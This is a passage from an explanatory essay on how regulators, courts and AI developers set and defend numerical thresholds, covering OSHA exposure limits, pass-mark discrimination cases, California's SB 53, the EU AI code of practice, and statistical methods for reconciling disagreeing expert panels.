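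The court rejected the new limits because OSHA had not explained them well enough, but the older limits that replaced them had received even less scrutiny. According to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, OSHA went back to enforcing the earlier limits in March 1993. Most of those dated from 1971, when the law allowed OSHA to adopt existing limits without public hearings or comments. Whether to abolish an arbitrary threshold therefore depends partly on what would replace it.

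### Pass marks that exclude one group more than another

Employers have had to defend pass marks in court when those marks excluded many more people of one race or sex. *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980) concerned an exam for New York police officers. The city had set the pass mark to produce the number of recruits it expected to need. The appeals court held that a mark with such unequal effects needs some independent basis. It suggested a professional estimate of the ability the job requires, or at least a natural break in the distribution of scores. An employer could therefore rely on an expert panel, and the court did not ask what mark a second panel would have set.

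Another appeals court set a stricter standard in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12 per cent of women passed, compared with almost 60 per cent of men. The court ruled that such a pass mark must reflect the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully, and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that standard.

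The authority eventually won when the appeals court accepted the pass mark in 2002. Its evidence showed that people who passed the run succeeded at 70 to 90 per cent on measures of police work, while those who failed it succeeded at 5 to 20 per cent. This evidence of consequences was a much stronger defence than an expert's assurance that 12 minutes seemed right. But it doesn't show that 12 minutes was a better mark than 12 and a half, because it compares everyone who passed with everyone who failed.

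### Court review since 2024

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. This affects part of the 1992 ruling against OSHA, because the court in that case had deferred to OSHA when it accepted that the agency could regulate many substances in a single rule.

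The change matters less for the choice between 0.07 and 0.08. In *Loper Bright*, the Court left in place the more lenient review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices, and recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion within limits. A day earlier, in *Ohio v. EPA*, it had suspended an air pollution rule because EPA had probably not answered an important objection adequately. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected the argument that Congress must put a numerical cap on the charges an agency collects. So agencies probably still don't have to prove that their number is the only correct one, but a poor explanation remains a serious weakness.

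In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without intentional discrimination. The order did not repeal the employment law that *Lanning* applied, and individuals can still sue under it.

### What California and the EU ask of AI developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by the size of the harm, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it does not specify how likely such an incident must be, or what a model must be able to do, before a developer has to act.

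Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. A company with a strict threshold could therefore be penalized for conduct that would be lawful for a competitor with a more lenient one. The law also gives companies some incentive to write vague thresholds, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise about "significant" help than one about a test score. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state can hold a company to its threshold whether or not another panel would have set the same one.

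The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more justification. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

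The code also requires a safety margin that allows for possible improvements in a model after testing, tests that underestimate its abilities, and safeguards that fail. The code does not require a second panel, but a company could reasonably widen its margin if separate expert panels disagreed about where a tier should begin.

### Defending a capability threshold

Glass's complaint is more serious for AI developers than for exam boards, because developers choose the thresholds that will bind them. His preference for measuring change would suggest stronger safeguards whenever a new model is clearly more capable than the last. The simplest proposed perplexity limit is similar, since it would stop any model that predicts text better than today's. Neither rule would show that existing models are safe.

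Developers could defend their thresholds by the procedure used to set them, but they have published little of the evidence this would require. OpenAI could easily add to it by publishing the individual answers of the outside experts it surveyed about its Critical biology threshold. Those answers would show whether a different set of experts might have changed the verdict on Astra.

The defence from consequences works best when both panels' thresholds would lead to the same safeguards. If a company already protects a model as though it had crossed the threshold for known biological weapons, a second panel that set the threshold somewhat lower would not change the safeguards. The defence works less well at the top of the scale, because OpenAI's Critical rating requires safeguards even inside the company. Whether a panel chose High or Critical could therefore determine whether staff may use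 the model at all.

### Ranges, margins and second looks

When panels disagree, an agency can publish the range of thresholds. EPA did this with ozone when it asked for comments on 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, describing 0.07 as highly precautionary and 0.09 as about as protective as the existing limit. This showed the public what was at stake in the final choice. But an accountable official still has to choose a point in the range and explain the choice, because factories or exam candidates that fall within the range need to know which side of the threshold they are on.

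That official could take the cautious end, which is 60 instead of 65 in the invented example. The cautious end is harder to identify for a professional exam, because a high pass mark protects patients and a low one protects competent candidates. The rule also becomes stricter as an agency consults more panels. If panels' thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of two averages 1.7 points below the long-run average, and the lowest of ten averages 4.6 points below it.

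Subtracting a margin from the panels' average avoids this problem. With only two panels, a margin of one standard error gives the same threshold as choosing the cautious end of the range. If the panels chose 60 and 65, the average is 62.5 and the standard error is 2.5, so the threshold is 60. With more panels, the standard error usually shrinks and the threshold moves closer to the average.

Margins can also accumulate unintentionally. If the first panel had already chosen 60 as a precaution, and the agency then lowered the threshold by another 5 points, the agency would restrict 135 more safe products to catch 9 more hazards. Chemical limits carry the same risk, because the uncertainty factors are already margins. The D.C. Circuit accepted that EPA could allow for caution throughout the process, as long as it explained how, and did not require EPA to find a safe level first and then subtract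 a separate margin.

The agency could instead retest products near the threshold. In the example, it would restrict everything above 65, clear everything below 60 and retest the 98 products in between. If the second test classified 80 per cent of them correctly, the agency would have 77 false alarms and 19 missed hazards overall. If a missed hazard counts as 10 false alarms, these errors would be equivalent to 265 false alarms, compared with 301 for a single threshold at 60. Retesting would be worthwhile if the cost per product were less than about a third of the cost of a false alarm.

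Panels could also disagree about the edges of this middle zone. Glass opened his essay with a rhyme about criteria that carry smaller criteria, without end. But mistakes at the edges usually do less damage than mistakes at a single threshold. A product on the wrong side of an edge gets an unnecessary test or misses a useful one, whereas a single threshold moves it directly from unrestricted to restricted. An AI developer could similarly apply temporary safeguards to a model near a capability threshold while running more tests. Companies already do roughly this when they treat a model as dangerous because they cannot rule out that it is, but they would need to set a date to reassess it, or the temporary classification could become permanent.
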